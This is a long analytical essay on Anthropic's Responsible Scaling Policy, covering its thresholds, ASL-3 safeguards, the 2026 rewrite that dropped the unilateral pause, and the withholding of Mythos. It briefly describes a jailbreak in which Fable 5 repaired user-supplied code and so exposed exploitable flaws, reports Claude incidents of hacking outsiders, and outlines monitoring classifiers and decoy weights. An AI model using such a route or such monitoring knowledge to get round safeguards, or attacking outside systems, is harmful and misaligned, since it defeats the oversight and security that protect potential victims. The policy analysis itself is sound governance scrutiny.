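A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year but no special expertise.

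Anthropic didn't claim that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It called the safeguards precautionary because the model was good enough at the relevant biology that the company could no longer rule the danger out, as it had with earlier models. Under version 2.0 and its successors, failing to rule out a danger counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic had foreseen that it might spend a long time unable to show that a model was either dangerous or safe.

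The rule about the burden of proof therefore tightened the policy and affected a release. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have sold Opus 4 with ordinary ASL-2 safeguards while its scientists kept arguing about the tests. The 2023 version might also have led to stricter safeguards, since Anthropic designed those tests to give early warning, but that would have depended on where it set the thresholds.

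The new deployment safeguards were meant to keep Claude from helping people make weapons. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's later description of its ASL-3 protections also includes exemptions for trusted users with a legitimate need, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, continual attempts by experts to break the safeguards, and tighter security around the weights. Under its October 2024 plan, a model that was cheap to run would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. The company also planned to allow only approved software on employees' computers and to plant fake model weights that would reveal an intruder.

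Anthropic expected ASL-3 security alone to require between 5% and 10% of its employees, and the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. These safeguards mostly benefit people who might otherwise die in an attack, few of whom are customers. But a purely commercial company would also want to avoid its chatbot helping a terrorist, so the safeguards are only moderate evidence that fear of catastrophe guided the decision. Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but almost none can inspect how Anthropic stores the weights.

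### Did the policy ever delay a model?

Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice than adding safeguards. Safeguards take staff time and computing power and annoy some customers, but the company can still sell the product. A delay can lose it first place, since leads last only about seven weeks. The pause clause provided for a delay, but for Opus 4, Anthropic is known only to have added safeguards.

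The release dates show no sign of a long delay. Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the average gap between Anthropic's main releases that year was 80 days. A delay of a week or two could easily go unnoticed in these figures, as could a longer one if Anthropic had originally hoped to release the model much sooner.

Anthropic's record of the policy's history lists no pause, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the record also omits the activation of the ASL-3 safeguards. The introduction to version 3.0, from February 2026, is better evidence. In it, Anthropic discussed what might happen if one company paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company could hardly have written that if the policy had already forced it to pause significantly.

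Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market's probability was close to zero by April 2026.

A policy can influence a company without causing a pause. If managers believe the next model will be held back until its safeguards are ready, they have a strong reason to build them in time. Anthropic counts this as a success and calls it a "forcing function", meaning a deadline that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. The claim is believable, because building the ASL-3 protections took great effort and staff from many teams, and few companies do that kind of work early unless something makes them.

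A company can avoid a pause by meeting the safeguard requirement or by easing it. In May 2025 Anthropic built new safeguards for Opus 4 and, just before it needed them, reduced what the security safeguards had to cover. Outsiders can't tell which step kept the release on schedule, or whether the old requirement would have delayed it.

### Did the rules bend as deadlines came near?

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The timing gives him some support. Version 2.0 took effect seven days before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.2 eight days before Opus 4. Releases in 2025 were about 80 days apart, so a change made at a random time would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling in the eight days before a release. The version 2.0 change matters less, because the upgraded Sonnet stayed at ASL-2 and no burdensome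 safeguard depended on the new wording.

A company may also change a rule near a deadline for honest reasons. People often read a rule closely only when they first have to apply it, and then find that it requires the wrong thing. Anthropic's account of the insider change fits that pattern. But the late corrections to ASL-3 security went in Anthropic's favour, which counts against the company. If it had only been learning what the standard should require, one would expect it to have found some missing protections as well.

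Anthropic's general reply is that it never presented the policy as fixed. It wrote in the first version's opening paragraph that the framework would "evolve over time". It published each new version and listed most of the changes, and after the policy's first year it concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. This is a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic secretly broke its rules, since critics could find most of the loosening in the company's own changelogs.

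It is a weaker answer to people who relied on how employees described the policy. When someone complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause clause. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. His words are consistent with that, but a policy that Anthropic could change whenever it liked was not much of a restraint, and Anthropic benefited from the impression that it was a stronger one. Habryka himself thinks the original policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

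Williams and Freund point out that the policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive was weak for Opus 4, since the safeguards were ready on the day of release.

Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder case in February 2026. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

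Anthropic didn't treat the threshold as crossed for Opus 4.6, though similar doubt had led it to do so for Opus 4. In its favour, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do when it released the previous Opus model, and this report addressed some of the same concerns. It had also already built the security that the threshold required, so declaring the threshold crossed would probably not have forced a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold from the policy, along with its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't.

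## Why did Anthropic give up its promise to pause alone?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to stop scaling whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It kept a narrower promise to delay a model in two situations, and it began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Some of its reasons for the rewrite concern faults in the old rules and would apply even to a company without rivals, but nearly all its reasons for dropping the pause commitment concern competition.

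### What Anthropic promised in version 3.0

Anthropic built the new policy around a table of four dangerous abilities. For each one, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every frontier company should do. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| Ability | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
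|---|---|---|
| Helping people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded teams |
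| Carrying out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with the training of new models | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Pursue its Roadmap goals and publish the results | A strong argument that covers hostile states, the company's own staff (including its chief executive) and the models' own goals |

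The recommendations for novel weapons and automated research would probably require security that stops state hackers, which is level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected to require itself to have that kind of security. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. But it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, along with its references to cyberattacks, without explaining why.

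Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic said these were not hard commitments, but it promised to try not to make a goal easier simply because it couldn't reach it. Its examples when it announced the policy included researching unusual ways to protect its models from theft and developing a testing method that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another was to keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for signs of misbehaviour by staff or models.

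The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. It must state whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own industry recommendations, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it too. That gave the trust a veto it didn't have under version 2.2, which only required Anthropic to inform or consult it.

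Anthropic promised an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model that could greatly speed up research and its public version left out information that a safety researcher would need. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model needed no review. Reviewers could not have a financial interest in Anthropic and were free to publish criticism of it.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

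Anthropic put its remaining promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development or AI. For the time being, Anthropic tests this only for AI research. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promised to delay such a model in two situations:

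- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It then delays development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all the companies that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It then delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

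Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do this.

Neither promise to delay applies to a model that can help people make weapons unless the model can also transform research. Anthropic did promise to keep its ASL-3 safeguards on models that can help people make weapons, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund thought it was unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't keep that promise.

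### One model under two versions

Suppose that on 1 March Anthropic finishes a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 both set a threshold at that level. Protecting the model from state hackers will take until 1 September.

Version 2.2 had detailed rules for missing safeguards only at ASL-3, and Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standards that this model would need. But it had made a general commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic would have applied the ASL-3 rules to ASL-4 as well.

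| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Find temporary protection of equal strength. Otherwise withdraw the model, delete its weights and stop training anything as capable | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Rivals are level and at least one is careless | The same, but Anthropic may lower its requirements if the rival seriously endangers the world. It must then admit the overall danger and press the US government to act | No duty to delay. Anthropic explains its decision in a Risk Report |
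| Rivals are level and all are careful | The same as when Anthropic is ahead | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| Anthropic can't tell how close or careful its rivals are | The same as when Anthropic is ahead | No duty to delay |

If Anthropic starts out clearly ahead and a careless rival catches up on 1 June, the two versions have fairly similar effects. Under version 2.2, Anthropic has to wait until about 1 June, when it may lower its requirements because of the rival. Under version 3.0, it has to wait only while it believes it has a significant lead, so its duty to wait might end in April or May, once it can see that the rival is catching up. If all its rivals are careful and already have the necessary security, Anthropic has to wait until 1 September under both versions.

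The two versions differ more when Anthropic doesn't know how close its rivals are, which will happen often because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to wait unless it could point to a careless rival, while under version 3.0 it may go ahead unless it has good evidence that it is alone or that every rival is careful. Such evidence will be rare because leads at the frontier are short.

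Now suppose the model can't speed up research but could help a team of biologists design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards both for releasing the model and for storing its weights, so it would have had to hold the model back. Under version 3.0, it has to apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength but doesn't have to wait for better ones, though it could choose to, even if no other company has such a model.

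### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't feel unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

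When Anthropic announced the policy, it added three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it couldn't persuade them with evidence like this.

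Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states, the top level on RAND's scale, was "currently not possible". That example is slightly unfair to the old policy, which set a minimum of level 4 for the most dangerous models. Anthropic had warned, though, that more might be needed. Finally, the company complained that the federal government had done little about AI safety and had turned to competitiveness and growth.

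The fullest account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build defences against state hackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake and, without compelling evidence of danger, would look like raising a false alarm.

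Karnofsky also described how the old rules distorted Anthropic's work. The company put great effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes a model's weights slow to steal, and he worried that it had neglected less exciting improvements to general security. To prepare for ASL-4, Anthropic seemed to have to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He confirmed that the company felt pressure not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold.

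In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against employees with access to the weights. Some staff had believed the company was aiming for that protection, but Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic probably couldn't have met the strict reading of its old standard when it released Opus 4, so loosening the standard may have helped it avoid a delay.

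One way to sort these reasons is to ask which would remain if every rival agreed to pause too.

| Reason | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| Rivals would keep going | No |
| No federal law binds everyone | No |
| One company can't build the highest safeguards | Partly. They would still be hard to build, but Anthropic could afford to wait for them |
| The thresholds are ambiguous | Yes |
| The old rules distorted the company's priorities | Yes |
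| The old rules discouraged honest risk assessments | Partly. A pause would cost less, so staff would have less reason to avoid triggering one |

The remaining reasons justify rewriting the thresholds and the lists of safeguards, but not removing the pause. Anthropic had already handled an ambiguous threshold by applying ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. It could have kept treating doubt as a reason for caution. Doubt became a reason to drop the pause only because Anthropic expected its rivals to keep going if it paused.

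Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, which he considers serious, and that the lack of regulation was nothing new. But when he explains why Anthropic shouldn't slow down, he grants that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, so by his own account competition was the deciding factor on that question.

Dropping the promise to pause alone doesn't show that Anthropic acted out of greed, since fear of careless rivals could lead to the same decision. Its promise to delay when it is ahead, and to use the time for safeguards, is somewhat better evidence of concern about safety, because a purely commercial company would want to exploit its lead. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would keep this promise, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead and whether its safety argument is strong.

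### Did the Pentagon dispute play a part?

Government pressure probably did not help to end the pause commitment, although Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that staff had discussed something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025 and that many of them had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months. Both men work for the company, but hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted them.

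Dropping the pause commitment also would not have settled the dispute, which was about how armed forces may use Claude. Version 3.0 contains no rule on that. The dispute could have influenced the publication date, since Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", but there is no evidence that it did.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if breaking them was right. He welcomes Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change in advance. But he says the old exception applied only when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first. The last claim is correct for weapons but too strong for automated research, where Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead.

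Anthropic's defenders reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause was never a central goal of such policies. METR's original proposal allowed a careful company to keep scaling if its rivals' conduct was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The company also had to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he would tone down that language today. In 2023, however, Anthropic allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, so readers of its policy had little reason to expect METR's looser one.

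Anthropic staff have conceded part of the critics' case. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Thomas said that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

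The extent of the harm this did is harder to establish. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A defender of the change replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that they had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Another commenter complained that hardly anyone was mentioning money. Anthropic's listing was expected to make Dario Amodei a billionaire, and Karnofsky too, through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. That is a good reason to want people without a stake in Anthropic to check Karnofsky's arguments, though it doesn't refute them. Even Oliver Habryka, a severe critic of the company, said that Karnofsky had been consistent about the policy over the years.

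Anthropic and its critics agree about the timing more than they seem to. Critics say Anthropic dropped the promise just as it might have started to constrain the company. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Two weeks before the change, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds. If a commitment counts as evidence only when a company keeps it as the required sacrifice grows, this one failed before Anthropic faced the full sacrifice.

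The change may also affect other companies' promises. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and they fear that some will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything in return. They wrote within weeks of the change, too early to see any such effect, but their worry follows from Anthropic's own theory of the race to the top. If rivals copied the policy because a leading company had adopted it, they can copy the retreat for the same reason, and dropping a commitment is much easier than taking one on.

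### Can disclosure replace a pause?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to claim its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

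Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive when rivals are level with it, but it overlooks the option of keeping the duty to wait whenever Anthropic would be the first to cross a threshold, including the thresholds for weapons. The argument about competition doesn't apply there, since the only company with a dangerous ability can wait without leaving that ability to careless rivals. The wait might last only a few weeks before somebody caught up, but a few weeks of work on safeguards would still be worth having for a model that could help to design a pandemic.

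The new disclosures are valuable, especially those about models that Anthropic uses internally, because a company can use a powerful model for months before selling it, and a dangerous model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to censor. They suggested small additions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

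Disclosure also puts less pressure on managers than a pause does. An unfinished safeguard could delay a launch under the old policy, but under version 3.0 it might become a paragraph in a report that few customers read. Karnofsky argues that embarrassment is enough, because companies work hard to avoid falling short of standards they have set in public. Fear of embarrassment was probably part of why the old policy worked, but the angry reaction to version 3.0 suggests that Anthropic can tolerate a fair amount of it.

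Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead whenever holding back would hurt the company. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period despite significant harm to itself.

### How the policy changed after February

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The table gives the main changes.

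| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic states that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover | Clarified |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3 (26 May) | A new definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | A new definition of the threshold for automated research | Mixed |
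| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report | Tightened |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the uncensored report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosened |

Anthropic added the passage on pausing in response to readers who had taken version 3.0 to mean that it would pause only in the situations listed in the appendix. It now wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which states an intention but imposes no new duty. The trust's power to demand an external review matters more, because the trustees no longer have to wait for a highly capable model. But they can keep a review private, in which case outsiders may learn nothing from it.

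The new weapons threshold covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 required far worse consequences. But a model now has to be more capable to cross it. Under version 3.0, it only had to significantly help an expert team. Now it has to replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whom the team would otherwise need to recruit.

The research threshold triggers both the promises to delay and the compulsory external review. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has counted it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double its previous pace, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 each year, counting both computing power and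 better methods, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

To cross Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose the fastest past improvement was a factor of 9 a year, and human researchers working alone would now manage only a factor of 3 because the easy discoveries are gone. If AI tools bring the total back up to 9, they have doubled the pace, since a factor of 9 is two successive factors of 3. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without speeding up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway recursive self-improvement, but it is less reassuring about theft, since a hostile state that stole those tools could also double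 the pace of its research.

Anthropic also narrowed what it must report about its internal models, and it described the changes to the reports' scope only as refinements and adjustments. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover any internal model that posed significantly more risk than the public ones under any of the four thresholds. By version 3.4, it had to cover internal models only for the risks of misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic can now keep an internal model with much greater biological abilities without discussing it in a Risk Report. Anthropic's own staff are unlikely to build a weapon with such a model, but somebody could steal it and do so.

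### What the new promises have delivered

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0, so another was due under its own timetable by late August 2026. Mowshowitz quoted the researcher Charles Foster, who said that, as far as he knew, no frontier developer had previously made such an explicit claim about the gap between its internal and public models.

External review progressed more slowly at first. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models required an external review yet, though it was running pilots. The company's update log, through 26 May, lists the trust's new powers over reviews but no completed review.

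The same log shows that by 2 April, 37 days after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic reported meeting two of the Roadmap's goals. It had launched its ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither achievement protects a model by itself. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and outsiders can't read the internal report. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out, which will be harder to meet.

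## What has Anthropic given up for safety since 2025?

In October 2026 Amodei published a list of recent choices that he said had been very costly to Anthropic. Most probably cost it something, though the public can rarely see how much. The clearest sacrifice was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for whatever lawful purpose it chose, but that dispute had little to do with the risk of catastrophe. Withholding the Mythos models from general sale fits the founders' fears better, but Anthropic may not have had enough chips to sell them widely anyway.

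### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's defence of a bill it was circulating in Congress, and asked what kind of company it really was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) sets out Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's answers, which fall into three groups.

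| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up its AI research, and says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace |
| It dropped the unilateral pause commitment and wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models | The company needs flexibility |
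| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were due to misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, said "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override some state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei disputed what most of these facts meant, not whether they were true. He then gave his own list, which he said "far outweigh[s]" Calvin's. It included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, and the clash with the Pentagon. A month later, according to Mowshowitz's copy of the passage, he linked to this reply as evidence that Anthropic puts its mission first.

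Most of Calvin's items concern how fast Anthropic is building AI and which rules bind it, while Amodei's mostly concern income and goodwill, so neither list offsets the other. A company can lose a good deal of money for safety and still speed up the AI race. Amodei's list is still relevant to whether Anthropic ever gives anything up for its principles, though he accepted that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced its decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

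### How long Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos model by February 2026, according to Amodei. The public learned of it in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on it after a data leak. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to around 40 organisations through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and that they could use the model only to defend computer systems.

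Mythos was dangerous because it was extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Mowshowitz's *AI #163* reported that it had found critical ones in every major operating system and browser, and predicted that an immediate release would "likely break the internet". Defenders and attackers look for the same weaknesses. An attacker can exploit one as soon as it is found, but a defender needs someone to write a repair and millions of people to install it. Letting defenders use Mythos first gives them time to make the repairs.

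That works only if attackers can't get the model too. But within weeks, Mowshowitz's *AI #165* reported that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Fable 5 is about as intelligent as Mythos but hands risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

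The public therefore got the model 63 days after the announcement, and three and a half to four months after Anthropic first had it. Most leads at the frontier are shorter than either delay, so Anthropic could have lost first place by waiting.

In this case, though, Anthropic seems to have had more time than usual. In June it estimated that many other companies might have models of this class within six to twelve months. If so, they were about 8 to 14 months behind in April, and waiting used up between a seventh and a quarter of Anthropic's lead. Its closest rival was probably less far behind, which would make the share larger. By November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market, OpenAI's newest model had caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

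Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the delay, because its remaining promises to delay a model didn't cover hacking ability. The company deserves some credit for waiting anyway, though it could have decided not to.

### Was Anthropic short of chips?

Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but told Fortune that "there is also a resource limitation at play". Anthropic had implied that Mythos was much larger and more expensive to run than Claude Opus, and Whaling thought the company probably didn't have enough chips to serve the public.

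If he is right, the delay cost Anthropic much less than it seems. Suppose that Opus customers already keep every chip busy, and that an answer from Mythos takes five times as much chip time as one from Opus. Anthropic then earns more by moving chips from Opus to Mythos only if customers will pay more than five times as much per answer. If they won't, Anthropic loses almost nothing by holding the larger model back, whatever its reason.

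The timing fits this explanation. Hindustan Times, citing the prospectus, reported that Anthropic agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years starting in May, and that it made several deals for SpaceXAI's computing power from May onwards. Anthropic was therefore gaining capacity at about the time it released Fable 5. But it was also finishing its safeguards then, so the release date is consistent with both explanations.

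The terms of access suggest that a shortage of chips wasn't Anthropic's only reason for restricting Mythos. A company that was only short of chips would have sold it to whoever paid most, but Anthropic allocated access according to how the model would be used. It also reserved the less restricted version for vetted organisations after Fable 5 came out, and was still doing so with Mythos 5.2 in November, when it was selling a similar model to everyone. Capacity may well have influenced when the public got Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept two versions.

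The other common suspicion is that Anthropic called Mythos dangerous to advertise it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay in a newsletter about the technology business, sympathised with cynics who see the company's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and pointed out that a version of the supposedly unreleasable model was on sale two months later. That version had filters that the first one lacked, so selling it did not in itself contradict the warnings. Anthropic also said nothing publicly about Mythos until a leak exposed it, which would be odd if the warnings were meant as advertising.

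Still, the attention was useful to Anthropic once it came. Mythos gave some of the world's largest companies access to Anthropic's technology shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos also helped repair relations with the White House.

Anthropic did not visibly suffer from keeping its best model, Mythos, off public sale. Its annualized revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in June. Sales might have grown faster with a general release. If annualized revenue averaged $38.5 billion during the 63 days of restricted access, Anthropic took in about $6.6 billion in that time, and a general release that raised sales by 10% would have added about $660 million. The 10% is an assumption, and if its chips were already fully used, the added revenue could have been close to zero.

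Many commercial companies would also have hesitated to release an unfiltered Mythos. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, whose goodwill Anthropic needs, would have been among the victims of an attack. But most of the possible victims had no connection to Anthropic. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, and weaker evidence that it will accept a large loss to prevent it.

### Who switched off Fable 5?

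On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the White House imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. Both models were then offline for about 18 days.

The administration blamed a jailbreak that Amazon had told it about. Fable was supposed to refuse requests to attack computer systems, but it would repair faulty code that a user supplied. Fable had to find a weakness to repair it, and the user could then exploit that weakness in other copies of the same software. The administration said Fable could return when Anthropic fixed this. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible, because no model can write secure code without being able to recognise insecure code. He also wrote that Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the weaknesses shown in the demonstration, in which case removing Fable protected very little.

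The government forced the suspension on Anthropic, though Anthropic decided how wide it was. Officials telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

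The episode still cost the company money. At June's rate, it earned about $2.3 billion from all its products in 18 days, but the loss must have been much smaller because customers could still use Opus 4.8. OpenAI lost time too, because the White House also held up its next model, GPT-5.6, as Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* described.

An anonymous biologist argued in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Amodei had published an essay comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons and calling for regulation. Officials who read it might well have treated a jailbreak as an emergency. If so, Anthropic's warnings sometimes lose it business, which is slight evidence that they are not only marketing. But the known trigger was Amazon's report, and nobody has shown that the essay made a difference.

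### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to about $200 million. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes these phrases from a court opinion and also gives the main dates.

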